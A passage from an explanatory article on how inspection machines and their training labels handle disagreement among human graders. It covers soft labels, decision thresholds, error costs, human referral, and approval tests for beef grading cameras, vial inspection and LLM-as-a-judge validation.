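On the paint line, a jury of the graders with limits of 2, 3 and 5 mm would reject scratches of 3 mm or more by majority vote, while one with limits of 4, 5 and 8 mm would reject scratches of 5 mm or more. The firm could switch between them without relabeling any panels. It could also give the buyer's inspectors two of the three seats, or drop a grader who retires. The choice of whose verdicts count becomes a setting that people can see and debate, whereas nobody has to state that choice under a simple majority vote.

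Predicting each grader's judgment separately also helps when graders see different parts. In the example of the night and day shifts, the model can attribute the low limit to the night grader instead of to dark paint. But if the night grader has never seen a white panel, the prediction for one is a guess based on how other people's standards vary with color. Gordon and colleagues' annotators each rated at least 20 comments, and any comment could go to people from many groups. A factory where each site grades only its own parts has no such overlap. The method also can't supply a standard that none of the five graders applies, such as a 1 mm limit set by a contract.

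### One expert's doubt about solar cells

The labels in ELPV, a widely used industrial dataset, record an expert's judgment rather than disagreement among graders, although they look like soft labels. The dataset has 2,624 pictures of solar cells, taken by running current through a solar module in a dark room so that the cells glow in the infrared and damaged areas show up dark. *A Benchmark for Visual Identification of Defective Solar Cells in Electroluminescence Imagery* (Buerhop-Lutz, Deitsch and colleagues, 2018) states that an expert categorized the cells by the likelihood of a defect. The *elpv dataset* software page calls the resulting number a "defect probability".

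*Automatic Classification of Defective Photovoltaic Module Cells in Electroluminescence Images* (Deitsch, Christlein and colleagues, 2018) explains that the number comes from one recognized expert, who looked at every cell and said whether it was functional or defective and whether they were confident in that judgment.

| Expert's answer | Recorded value | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Functional, confident | 0% | 1,508 |
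| Functional, not confident | 33% | 295 |
| Defective, not confident | 67% | 106 |
| Defective, confident | 100% | 715 |

Deitsch and colleagues chose 33 and 67 percent to represent doubt. The 33 percent is not the share of graders who rejected the cell, since there was only one grader, or a measured frequency, since nobody checked how many of the 295 cells turned out to be bad. The researchers labeled all 401 doubtful cells defective, including those the expert had leaned toward calling functional, and used the percentages as weights to make these labels count for less in training.

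With cross-entropy, a soft label of 0.33 pulls the model's output toward 0.33, while a "defective" label with a weight of 0.33 pulls it toward 1, only less strongly. A model trained only on cells weighted this way would learn to call them all defective.

Later users have had to decide what the four values mean. *Segmentation of cell-level anomalies in electroluminescence images of photovoltaic modules* (2021) reduces them to two classes and counts every value above zero as defective, which gives 1,116 defective cells (43 percent). A cutoff at one-half would have given 821 (31 percent), and counting only confident verdicts would have given 715 (27 percent). *A Comprehensive Case Study on the Performance of Machine Learning Methods* (2024) sorts solar cells into functional, mildly, moderately and severely defective, after noting that experts record a verdict and a level of confidence. These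 classes appear to be the same four values under new names. If so, they treat an expert's doubt about a cell as a mild defect, even though a faint line that could be a dangerous crack or a harmless feature of the crystal is not a mild defect in either case.

Doubt and disagreement can also occur separately. The five paint-line graders are all confident about a 4.5 mm scratch, yet they split three to two. All five may be very unsure about a blurred photograph. Asking graders how sure they are will identify the blurred photograph but miss the scratch.

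People are also not very good at putting numbers on their doubt, according to research that Pavlovic and colleagues cite. Pavlovic and colleagues instead had annotators answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. Stated probabilities can still be a useful check on vote shares. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) had three experts estimate the probability that objects in photographs belonged to a given class. Their average was around 0.75 to 0.85 for objects that the crowd found clear, 0.4 to 0.5 for ambiguous ones and 0.15 to 0.3 for wrongly labeled ones. The experts and the crowd ranked the groups in the same order, but the experts avoided extreme probabilities even in clear cases.

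### The threshold picks a grader

Suppose a model predicts the five graders' split perfectly. The decision threshold then determines which scratches fail.

| Reject when the predicted share is at least | Shortest scratch rejected | Grader with that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 mm | strictest |
| 40% | 3 mm | second strictest |
| 60% | 4 mm | middle |
| 80% | 5 mm | second most lenient |
| 100% | 8 mm | most lenient |

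An engineer who sets the threshold is in effect choosing a grader, perhaps while believing it is a technical adjustment. The common default of 50 percent selects the grader with the 4 mm limit, as a majority vote would. Soft labels therefore do not change the limit unless someone moves the threshold. Their advantage is that lowering it to 30 percent immediately produces the 3 mm limit, whereas training on majority labels gives a model no basis for distinguishing a 3 mm scratch from a 1 mm one, because both are labeled "good".

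In practice, the model will smooth out the steps between graders and be wrong by a few percentage points, so a threshold of exactly 100 percent might reject nothing. Thresholds halfway between the steps, such as 90 percent for the most lenient grader, are safer.

For thresholds to match individual graders, everyone must also rank the panels in the same order. The three graders in the earlier example object to length, depth and closeness to an edge respectively, so a threshold of one-third rejects every scratch with any of these faults, which is stricter than any one grader. A threshold applies the same standard only while the group stays the same. If a newcomer with a 3 mm limit replaces the grader with the 8 mm limit and the firm retrains the model, the 60 percent threshold will reject scratches from 3 mm instead of 4 mm.

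### What an error costs

Costs offer a way to set the threshold without choosing a favorite grader. Let *p* now be the probability that a particular part is defective, with *C_r* and *C_e* again the costs of a false reject and an escape. Passing the part has an expected cost of *pC_e*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C_r*. Rejection is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_r}{C_r+C_e}.$$

If repainting a good panel costs $20 and passing a defective one costs $180, the cutoff for repainting is a 10 percent probability of a defect. If the two errors cost the same, the cutoff is 50 percent. This is the same rule as the criterion in signal detection theory, applied to a probability instead of a grader's impression.

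The cutoff depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose the producer pays $20 of the $180 and the buyer pays the rest. The producer's cutoff is then 50 percent, although 10 percent would be cheapest for the two firms together. Substituting the graders' split for *p* in the rule would give a limit of 4 mm with the producer's costs and 2 mm with the joint costs.

Treating the share of graders who would reject a part as the probability that it will fail in use is usually a mistake. If a firm ships 1,000 panels with 4.5 mm scratches and 20 of them rust or come back, the probability of failure is 2 percent. That is under the 10 percent cutoff, so the panels should pass even though 60 percent of the graders would reject them. The share can also understate the risk, which is more dangerous. If only one inspector in five notices a hairline crack, the share is 20 percent, but the crack may be almost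 certain to grow.

Deitsch and colleagues point out that visible defects in solar cells don't necessarily reduce a module's efficiency. Breaks in the thin metal lines that collect the current typically reduce power so little that the dataset doesn't count them as defects. A microcrack can be very hard to see and may do no harm at first, but it can grow and eventually impair the module. The expert who labeled the dataset concentrated on defects known to cut power by more than 3 percent, but had no measurements of power loss for these cells. A model trained on those labels therefore predicts the expert's verdicts, which reflect power loss only as well as the expert could judge it. To estimate failure itself, a firm needs data from returns, field measurements or tests that run parts until they break.

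The share is the right probability in one situation, when the only consequence of a scratch is that the buyer's inspector may refuse the panel and that inspector is equally likely to be any of the five graders. A 4.5 mm scratch then has a 60 percent chance of causing the loss. Much inspection of paint and other cosmetic surfaces is close to this situation, but inspection of welds or medicines is not.

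Disagreement might also tell us how much an error matters. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, argue that a mistake on an item that splits the annotators six to four is more forgivable than one on which all ten agree. They give each item a cost based on its votes:

$$\text{cost}=\left|\ln\frac{n_{\text{reject}}+1}{n_{\text{pass}}+1}\right|$$

With five graders, an item with a three-to-two split has a weight of 0.29 and an item with a unanimous verdict has a weight of 1.79, so an error on a unanimous item counts about six times as much. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the items the model gets wrong divided by the total weight of all items.

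Kang and Mussmann tried this on online comments and on 8,040 barn-camera pictures that several people had checked for injuries to turkeys. On the comments, a model with a 5.3 percent error rate had a weighted rate of 1.8 percent. On the turkeys, the best model's error rate was 4.8 percent, or 2.3 percent when weighted. So most of the errors were on items that people also disagreed about. Using the error weights during training did not consistently help. It lowered the weighted error on turkeys from 4.2 to 3.6 percent with a simpler model, but raised it from 10.4 to 11.1 percent on photographs of plants, where the error weights came from another AI model's confidence ratings.

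The weighted rate is useful for finding where a model goes wrong, but using it to measure harm assumes that contested items matter less. Kang and Mussmann acknowledge that this may not hold and that unanimity can reflect a shared bias. In inspection, votes may also be split because most graders overlooked a serious crack, in which case the formula gives little weight to the most dangerous item in the batch. And when a buyer and a producer are arguing over scratches between 2 and 8 mm, the money depends on the contested panels, yet a machine could get all of them wrong under the contract and still have an excellent weighted score.

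### Sending contested items to a person

A machine can pass the clearly good items, reject the clearly defective ones and refer the rest to a human reviewer. Thomsen, Mantel and colleagues propose this for solar cells, with a model that calculates a confidence level for each prediction and can send the uncertain ones to an expert. The expert's labels then go into the next round of training.

If a review costs *c* and the reviewer is always right, referral is worthwhile when it costs less than either automatic verdict, which means when

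$$\frac{c}{C_e}<p<1-\frac{c}{C_r}.$$

With the earlier costs of $20 and $180, a $10 review is worth its cost for parts whose probability of being defective is between about 6 and 50 percent. For a $2 review, the range is about 1 to 90 percent. Cheap reviews can therefore justify referring a very large number of parts. If a line makes 10,000 panels a day and refers 3 percent of them, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each will need two and a half hours a day.

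The machine also has to refer the right parts. A model trained on majority labels learns to be equally confident about 4.5 mm and 9 mm scratches, so it may never refer the shorter ones. Soft labels should help, but *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) found that with three to five annotators per item, they lowered models' confidence only somewhat on the items people disagreed on, and models were generally still no less confident about those items than about others. In a 2019 study of medical second opinions, cited by Kang and Mussmann, Raghu and colleagues got better results by training a model to predict disagreement directly than by relying on a classifier's confidence.

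An output near the middle can also have two causes. Suppose an engineer trains five copies of the model from different random starting points. If all five give a panel 0.6, they have probably learned that graders are split on such panels. If three give it nearly 1 and two give it nearly 0, the average is again about 0.6, but the copies disagree, most likely because the training data held few panels like it. Inoshita and Ueno separate the two kinds of uncertainty by subtracting the average uncertainty within the copies from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. Any competent grader can label an unfamiliar panel, but when graders are split on a familiar kind of panel, someone has to decide what the standard is, because another opinion won't settle it.

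Suppose the machine passes scratches under 2 mm, rejects those of 8 mm or more and refers everything in between to a human reviewer. The most lenient of the five graders would pass every referred panel, and the strictest would fail every one. If the five take daily turns as reviewer, a 4.5 mm scratch fails on three days out of five. The machine has settled only the cases that nobody disputed, and the outcome of the rest depends on who is reviewing that day. Gruber and colleagues treat the choice of annotator as a separate step when they describe how to collect labels under disagreement, and a firm that sets up a review desk should treat the choice of reviewer the same way.

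A single permanent reviewer would make the results more uniform, but not perfectly uniform. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a test set for sorting used data-center hardware, an annotator who saw the same item again about 200 tasks later chose the original class 84 percent of the time. In See's experiment with weapons inspectors, second looks at uncertain parts also did little to improve accuracy. A reviewer who can see the machine's score may also go along with it.

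Referral works much better when the reviewers share a standard, because they can then correct the machine's mistakes instead of replacing its limit with their own. The referred panels can help create that standard, since they show the buyer and the producer which scratches the manual leaves unresolved and how many there are. If the two firms rule on a few dozen of these panels and keep some as limit samples, reviewers can compare later panels with the samples, and the machine can learn the new limit and grade most of the panels it now refers.

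## How is a machine approved when there is no agreed right answer?

An official test of an inspection machine needs right answers to compare with the machine's verdicts. A gauge can supply them for bolts, but no instrument can for the "conformation" of a beef carcass, as European graders call its shape. Regulators therefore appoint a *reference panel*, a group of experts whose combined verdict counts as correct, or they measure how well human inspectors do and require the machine to match them. Either way, they must decide how to treat contested items. The European test for beef and sheep carcasses keeps them and treats the panel's median verdict as correct. The American test for beef cameras removes carcasses on which the experts differ widely. Makers of injectable medicines use a test that ignores containers that inspectors reject only some of the time.

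### A European jury and its median

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1182* (2017), which is still in force, lets a member state license a grading machine that has passed a test. An annex, *Authorisation of automated grading methods for beef and sheep carcasses*, lists the conditions. The state assembles a jury of at least five licensed experts, two from that state and each of the others from a different member state. They grade at least 600 carcasses independently and anonymously, without seeing the machine's results.

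The experts on the jury judge conformation and fat cover separately. For beef, the conformation classes are E, U, R, O and P, with an optional class S for exceptionally muscular animals, and the test divides every class into three subclasses. The test treats the jury's median grade as the correct one. Because the jury must have an odd number of members, the median is always a grade that at least one expert gave. The machine earns or loses points on each carcass.

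| Machine's distance from the median | Points for conformation | Points for fat cover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One subclass | 6 | 9 |
| Two subclasses | −9 | 0 |
| Three subclasses | −27 | −13 |
| More than three subclasses | −48 | −30 |

To pass, the machine needs at least 60 percent of the maximum points on each scale. Its average error, or bias, must be within 0.30 of zero for conformation and 0.60 for fat cover. The slope of the line relating its grades to the jury's must be between 0.85 and 1.15 for conformation and between 0.70 and 1.30 for fat cover. A slope well below 1 would mean that the machine grades very good and very poor carcasses too close to the middle of the scale.

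Suppose a machine is wrong by one subclass on every carcass, alternately too high and too low. It scores 6 points out of 10 on each carcass for conformation, or exactly 60 percent, and 90 percent for fat cover. Its errors cancel, so the bias is zero, and because they are unrelated to the quality of the carcass, the slope is about 1. The machine passes without ever matching the jury's grade. However, one subclass is a small error. If the carcasses are spread evenly over the subclasses, about two-thirds of them will still be in the right main class.

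The bias limit rules out a machine that is one subclass too generous on every carcass, but it still allows one that is too generous on some of them. If bias is measured in subclasses, as the points are, a machine can grade conformation one subclass too high on 30 percent of carcasses and exactly right on the rest. It would score 88 percent, with every error favoring the farmer. For fat cover, it can be one subclass off in the same direction on 60 percent of carcasses and score 94 percent.

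Contested carcasses stay in the test and count as much as any other. Suppose five experts grade a carcass R, R, R+, U− and U−, where the plus and minus signs mark subclasses. The median is R+, which only one of them chose. A machine that grades the carcass U−, as two experts did, loses four points, just as it would if all five had chosen R+. On the same scale, the experts would average 6.8 out of 10 on this carcass. If they had each chosen a different one of five neighboring subclasses, they would average 0.8. The test sets no minimum for agreement among the jury, so a low score may mean that the machine is poor or that the carcasses were hard to agree on.

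Carcasses can be excluded from the test in two ways. The coordinator, who isn't on the jury, may reject a carcass for "objective reasons to be specified", but the annex has no rule on whether a badly split jury is such a reason. The machine is also allowed to fail to grade up to 5 percent of the carcasses that are fit for automated grading. If it fails mainly on unusual animals, the remaining sample is easier to grade than the carcasses it will handle in use.

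A state can accept another state's test if the carcasses tested represented its own herds well enough. It can also approve changes to a licensed machine if the changed machine still meets the test's minimum accuracy. A machine that scored 85 percent could therefore score 60 percent after an update and keep its license.

Britain kept the points and limits after leaving the EU, in its own version of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/1182* (2017), although the official text carries a notice that some amendments have not yet been entered. Two machines are approved, according to the government guidance *Classification by automated grading techniques*. Their approval rests on an EU test in March 2010 and a second test, completed in July 2023, of changes to machine specifications. Carcasses must be trimmed exactly as they were in those tests. The Rural Payments Agency, which licenses slaughterhouses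 in England and Wales, may suspend or revoke a license if somebody moves the machine.

Once a grading machine is in use in Britain, the slaughterhouse must record the machine's grade unchanged. A farmer who disagrees can complain to the slaughterhouse, but the label stays the same even if both agree that another grade is correct. The agency hears no appeals, and the slaughterhouse decides on any compensation. A licensed human grader steps in only when the machine breaks down or fails to produce a grade, whereas in the approval test a jury could overrule the machine on any carcass.

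### Beef cameras and the carcasses that experts dispute

In the United States, a camera has to predict the marbling score. USDA's *Instrument Approval Process* (procedure QAD 511), in effect since June 2025, requires 2,000 carcasses at each of two plants in different regions, spread over the whole marbling scale.

| Degree of marbling | Scores start at | Grade | Carcasses required per plant |
|---|---|---|---|
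| Practically Devoid | 100 | below Select | 50, including Traces |
| Traces | 200 | below Select | (counted above) |
| Slight | 300 | Select | 400 |
| Small | 400 | Choice | 600 |
| Modest | 500 | Choice | 400 |
| Moderate | 600 | Choice | 300 |
| Slightly Abundant | 700 | Prime | 200 |
| Moderately Abundant | 800 | Prime | 50, including Abundant |
| Abundant | 900 | Prime | (counted above) |

Three senior USDA experts independently score each carcass in good light, to the nearest 10 units, and the average of their scores is the official marbling score. USDA then ranks the carcasses by official score and puts every other one into a calibration set, which the manufacturer may use to adjust the camera's software. The rest form the test set. The same three people therefore supply both the training labels and the test answers, so a camera that reproduces their scoring habits will do well on the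 test.

USDA removes a carcass from the test if the standard deviation of the three experts' scores is greater than 50 units, or if any one score is 50 units or more from their average. With three experts, the first condition is unnecessary. The standard deviation of three numbers, as USDA calculates it, is never larger than the distance from their average to the number farthest from it, so any carcass that meets the first condition also meets the second.

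| Experts' scores | Average | Greatest distance from average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400, 400, 480 | 427 | 53 | removed |
| 350, 400, 450 | 400 | 50 | removed |
| 400, 440, 490 | 443 | 47 | stays |
| 370, 390, 440 | 400 | 40 | stays |

The rule treats a single outlying score more strictly than general disagreement. In the first row, two experts give the same score and the third is 80 units away, so the rule excludes the carcass. In the third row, all three scores differ and span 90 units, nearly a full degree of marbling, but the rule keeps the carcass. The carcass in the last row counts as Choice because its average score is exactly 400, although two of the three experts placed it in Select. The European method would use the median, 390, and classify the carcass as Select.

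Removing disputed carcasses is reasonable. If the experts are 100 units apart, their average is a poor standard, and a camera score that differs from it may not be wrong. One of the experts' scores may also have been written down incorrectly. But the procedure sets no limit on how many carcasses the rule may remove. Disputed carcasses still get a grade on the production line, and the test gives no information about how the camera handles them. USDA could keep the rule and report the camera's errors on the removed carcasses separately.

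For the carcasses that remain, USDA looks at the *residual*, the camera's score minus the official one. The average residual must be within 10 units of zero, and the standard deviation may be at most 35 units. The slope, which is how much the residual tends to rise or fall with marbling, may be at most 7.5 units per degree in either direction.

These limits leave a lot of uncertainty near a grade line. Take a carcass with an official score of 420, just inside Choice, and a camera with no bias and a standard deviation of 35. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the camera scores the carcass below 400 is

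$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{400-420}{35}\right)=\Phi(-0.57)\approx 0.28 .$$

The camera therefore grades this carcass Select 28 percent of the time. The table shows the corresponding chance for other carcasses and for cameras with the maximum permitted bias.

| Official score | Camera 10 units low | No bias | Camera 10 units high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 50% | 39% | 28% |
| 420 | 39% | 28% | 20% |
| 440 | 20% | 13% | 8% |
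| 460 | 8% | 4% | 2% |

So one approved camera can downgrade a carcass with a score of 420 nearly twice as often as another. Real cameras may err much less than the limits allow, and they also make the opposite error, grading some carcasses just below the line as Choice. Part of the 35 units also comes from the experts' own inconsistency, because averaging three people's scores doesn't remove all error.

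Photographing the carcass again would do little to correct a wrong grade. In an earlier phase of the test, the camera measures at least 200 stationary carcass sides three times each. For 95 percent of the sides, all three scores must be within 20 units of their average. If the errors follow a bell curve, this allows a standard deviation of only about 10 units between repeated measurements. A camera that only just met the limits in both phases would therefore make mostly the same error each time it measured the same carcass.

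For minor upgrades, the maker may compare the new version's scores with the approved camera's instead of the experts' official scores. If the approved camera scored 10 units below the experts and the upgrade scores 10 units lower still, the upgrade passes even though it is 20 units below the experts. The procedure also makes every approval conditional for at least a year, during which USDA may order further tests.

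USDA approved three new instruments in August 2025, bringing the total to five. One, from Global Meat Imaging, uses a Google Pixel 7a smartphone and is approved only for marbling. The other two, from MEQ and from JBT/Marel/E+V, can also predict ribeye area and yield grade, which estimates how much meat the carcass will give. The marbling requirements cover scores but don't settle where a camera's grade lines should fall, which was in dispute from 2006 to 2009.

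Neither beef test measures whether the machine does better than the graders it replaces. A camera could fail USDA's test and still be closer to the official score than a tired grader with a few seconds per carcass, or pass and be further from it.

### Matching the inspectors of injectable medicines

Drug makers have to inspect every container of an injectable medicine for particles, cracks and other defects. When they test a machine for this, they usually know which containers hold a particle, because they assembled the test kit. They are less sure which particles are large enough to count as visible. *Visual Inspection of Medicinal Products for Parenteral Use* (Posset, Krumbein and colleagues, 2025), an industry guide from the ECA Foundation, uses a definition that depends on how often people notice the particle. A visible particle measures 150 micrometers or more, and people can detect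 it in a clear solution with a probability of at least 70 percent. Colored or shiny particles may count at 50 micrometers or less.

The usual test follows a method that Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner published in 1980. A3P's *Improving the efficiency & reliability of AVI qualification* (2023) describes how LEO Pharma, a Danish drug maker, applied it at a plant in Vernouillet, France. The engineers made up a kit in which 10 percent of the units contained a particle of glass, steel, plastic, fiber or piston seal, in several sizes. Five inspectors each went through the kit ten times, which gave 50 verdicts per unit. The share of rejections among these is the unit's *probability of detection*, and it determines the unit's zone:

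- below 30 percent, the accept zone
- from 30 to just under 70 percent, the grey zone
- 70 percent and above, the reject zone

The machine then inspects the same kit repeatedly. If *n* units are in the reject zone, and people reject unit *i* with probability *p_i* and the machine with probability *a_i*, the machine passes when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\;\ge\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i .$$

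The sums cover only the reject zone. Most contested units are in the grey zone, where the machine can reject all or none of them without affecting the result. If the five paint-line graders, with their limits of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 mm, took part in such a test, scratches of 3 mm to just under 5 mm would fall in the grey zone and longer ones in the reject zone. A machine with a limit of 2, 3, 4 or 5 mm would pass. A machine that rejected every panel would also pass, because the formula doesn't count false rejects, so the factory would need a separate limit for those.

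The method also pools all 50 verdicts on a unit, so a 60 percent rejection probability may come from three inspectors who always reject the unit and two who never do, or from five who each reject it six times out of ten. LEO Pharma's records, with ten verdicts from each inspector, would distinguish these cases, but the method would put the unit in the grey zone and exclude it from the calculation in both.

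Averaging also lets a machine offset poor detection of hard units with better detection of easy ones. If people detect five units with probabilities of 100, 95, 90, 75 and 70 percent, their average is 86 percent. A machine that detects the first three every time and the last two only 65 percent of the time has the same average and passes, although it detects the two hardest units less often than people do. Posset and colleagues accept this and recommend comparing detection rates by category of defect rather than by individual container.

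In one respect, the method is slightly biased against the machine. Suppose some units have a true detection probability of exactly 70 percent. After 50 inspections each, a little more than half of them will by chance have 35 or more rejections and enter the reject zone, with a measured average of about 75 percent. A machine exactly as good as the inspectors would average 70 percent on these units and fall short of the inspectors' measured average. The effect is small if most particles in the kit are easy to see. Posset and colleagues ask for statistical equivalence over at least ten inspections, which leaves some room for chance.

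LEO Pharma's product can contain harmless bubbles, and if a machine rejects a container because of a bubble, it can seem to have detected a particle that is also there. The engineers therefore checked the recorded images, but 50 runs with several cameras produced around 4,000 image sequences. To reduce the work, they used tables by Knapp and Lee Abramson that give the number of runs needed for 95 percent confidence. If people and the machine both have an average detection rate of 88 percent, 12 runs are enough with 80 units in the reject zone, but 31 are needed with 30 units because there are fewer units to average over.

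In production, Posset and colleagues allow a "grey channel" for containers on which the machine can't reach a clear result. These containers can stand until any bubbles have gone, and then somebody inspects them again. Inspectors also examine a random sample of the containers that passed. Under chapter 790 of the US Pharmacopeia, which the guide cites, a few particles in the sample needn't stop the batch if the number is within the sampling limit and they come from the manufacturing process itself.

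This test compares the machine with human inspectors, which does not ensure that it is safe. If people detect a certain kind of glass splinter only a quarter of the time, the splinter is in the accept zone, and a machine that never detects it can pass. For cases like this, Posset and colleagues mention the alternative of setting the required detection rate in advance, regardless of how well people perform.

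### Europe's draft rules on AI

European regulators are preparing a general rule for AI in drug manufacturing. The European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft, *Annex 22*, for consultation in July 2025. It would apply to models that learn from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, so it would cover a neural network that decides whether a vial is acceptable.

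The draft requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a firm would first have to measure how well its human inspectors perform, as the Knapp method does. The draft also requires test data labels with "a very high degree of correctness" and suggests verifying them with several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. A laboratory can identify a particle, but when the question is whether a faint scratch on the glass is acceptable, consulting several experts may only show that they disagree, and the draft gives no method for combining their verdicts.

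It does limit what a firm may do with contested items afterward. The test data have to cover common and rare variations, and the firm has to document and fully justify every exclusion. The firm could still use a rule like USDA's, but would have to defend it. If the model's confidence in a verdict is very low, the firm should consider having it answer "undecided". Like referral to a human reviewer, this might catch few contested items if the model learned from majority labels.

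In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari writes that under the draft, a firm may test its model less when a person makes the final decision, but must then monitor that person's consistency as it would in any manual process. Bhandari considers the monitoring harder, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a reviewer is consistent.

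The text may still change. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments in February and expected a final version by the end of the year, but the annex was still a draft in early November. One open question is whether the final version will keep the draft's exclusion of large language models, and of models that continue learning during use, from critical work. The agency held a workshop on the annex in the summer of 2026, which it said was meant to gather expert evidence for the guidance. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing the exclusion and wanted advice on possible safeguards.

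### Comparing the machine with each grader

Researchers who use language models to rate texts have a similar problem. They want to know whether a model can replace human raters on questions that people disagree about and that have no answer key, such as whether a summary is coherent. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed testing whether the model agrees with the human raters at least as well as they agree with each other.

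The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time. On each item, it counts how many of the remaining raters agree with the model and how many agree with the rater who was left out. Let *ρ_f* be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that rater, and *ρ_h* the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both. The model beats the rater if a statistical test shows that

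$$\rho_f>\rho_h-\varepsilon .$$

The allowance *ε* accounts for the model's lower cost, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the raters are experts. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

We can try this on the paint line, with equal numbers of scratches at each length from 1 to 9 mm and enough panels to rule out chance. The average in the table is the mean of *ρ_f* over the five graders.

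| Machine's limit | Average *ρ_f* | Graders beaten | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0.91 | 5 of 5 | pass |
| 3 mm | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | pass |
| 4 mm | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | pass |
| 5 mm | 1.00 | 5 of 5 | pass |
| 8 mm | 0.73 | 2 of 5 | fail |

The test rules out the most lenient limit but can't choose among 3, 4 and 5 mm. When it leaves out one grader, the remaining four either agree with the machine or split two to two on the scratches that would distinguish these limits. The result doesn't help a buyer and a producer who are arguing about those scratches. If the contract sets the limit at 2 mm, the only machine that follows it gets a lower average than three machines that don't.

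Calderon and colleagues prove that a model gets a perfect average if it always gives the majority vote on categorical verdicts, or the mean on numerical scores. The test therefore has an ideal answer for each item, and for marbling scores it would be the average that USDA already uses. The pass mark is new because it depends on how well people do on the same items. Where the experts disagree widely, a machine has a lower standard to meet on average, although it may also be harder to show that it beats them.

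Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. One of the ten datasets contained photographs of skin lesions, and judging these is fairly similar to inspection. All the models tested on it passed on questions about color, such as whether the lesion had a bluish glow, but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. The models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, but a factory should still expect results to vary by type of defect and test each type separately.

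Rare defects are a serious problem for this method. Suppose 100 parts come straight from a production line, two of them are defective, and all the graders agree about every part. A machine that passes everything matches the graders on 98 parts, so *ρ_f* is 0.98 and *ρ_h* is 1. The difference of 0.02 is far below the allowance of 0.2, so the machine beats every grader despite missing both defects. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for lopsided data, and a factory would have to use it or add defective parts to the sample.

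*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this particular failure. It repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts for each item, replaces one verdict with the model's and measures how Krippendorff's alpha changes. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (one minus alpha) by at most 10 percent, adjusted for panel size. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed panels must stay above about 0.56. In the example with 100 parts, replacing one of three graders with the machine that passes everything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.5. The machine fails because the graders agreed completely, so the test allows no increase in disagreement.

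This version also suits factories better because the same people don't have to grade every item. Each part needs several verdicts, but they can be anonymous and come from different shifts. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 collections, and 35 percent of the model-collection combinations passed with a standard prompt. With the best prompt for each model, 47 percent passed.

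They advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2, because the raters then share hardly any common standard for the machine to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass even when its verdicts differ from those of a smaller group of raters. If each verdict is labeled with the rater's group, the test can be run separately within each group. In a factory, the groups could be the buyer's inspectors and the producer's. If a machine passed with the producer's group and failed with the buyer's, the two firms would know they had a disagreement to settle before installing it.

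Both tests measure how closely a machine's judgments match people's, which is enough when people's judgment defines the quality being inspected. But a weld crack exists whether or not inspectors see it. The American bridge inspectors missed nearly all the weld cracks, so a machine that found none would have agreed with them almost perfectly. For defects that cause physical harm, the test should include parts whose condition is known independently, for example because the defects were planted or the parts were X-rayed or cut open.

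### When either verdict is reasonable

All of these tests assume that each expert has one verdict per item. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) question this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. A rater may find two answers defensible and choose one only because the form allows a single answer. Guerdan and colleagues call a task *indeterminate* if an item can have more than one correct rating. They suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, and they call the marked answers a *response set*.

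Suppose ten graders inspect a panel with a 4.5 mm scratch. Four think it must fail, two think it must pass, and four think either verdict would be reasonable. If the last four reject the panel when they have to choose, the vote is eight to two for rejection. If they pass it, the vote is six to four for passing. The majority label, used as the correct answer in a test, changes even though the graders' opinions are the same.

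In their model, Guerdan and colleagues separate three sources of variation in a recorded split *O*:

$$O=F\,(E\,\theta)$$

Here *θ* gives the share of raters who would hold each response set after careful thought. *E* describes lapses, such as overlooking an answer one would have considered reasonable, and *F* describes how people choose a single answer from their set. *E* and *F* are tables of probabilities, assumed to be the same for every rater, so only *θ* reflects real differences of opinion. A machine and a group of people could have the same *θ* and still give different verdicts because they choose differently between acceptable answers.

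Guerdan and colleagues compared ways of validating five commercial language models that rated how toxic online comments were. When they used the standard method, comparing the models with a single human label per item, they picked a model that performed 34 percent worse than the one they chose after allowing for items with more than one reasonable label. The figure comes from one task, and toxicity probably leaves more room for interpretation than most inspection does.

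A factory could adopt the idea by adding a third button to the grader's screen, labeled "either verdict is acceptable". The button wouldn't settle the dispute between the paint-line graders, who each have a firm limit, but it would show how many recorded disagreements come from graders who would accept either verdict.

USDA could also ask each expert for the range of marbling scores they consider defensible, and count a camera as correct if its score falls within most experts' ranges. Carcasses that the experts dispute could then stay in the test, with wider margins than the rest. The producer would still receive either the Select or the Choice price for each carcass, so the camera's score near 400 would matter just as much as before.

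## Whose standard does the machine end up enforcing?

A machine passes an approval test by matching the test's answers, and the people who supplied those answers may apply a different standard from the graders the machine replaces. Suppose the paint firm's contract forbids scratches "visible from 3 meters". Senior experts take this to mean scratches of 2 mm or more, most of the five graders reject scratches of 4 mm or more, and painted panels rust only when a scratch reaches 6 mm. The machine could enforce the experts' reading, the graders' working standard, or the contract's purpose of preventing rust. It can't enforce the written standard directly, because the contract gives no length and somebody has to interpret it.

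The US Department of Agriculture had to make this choice for its beef cameras, and the dispute left a fairly full record.

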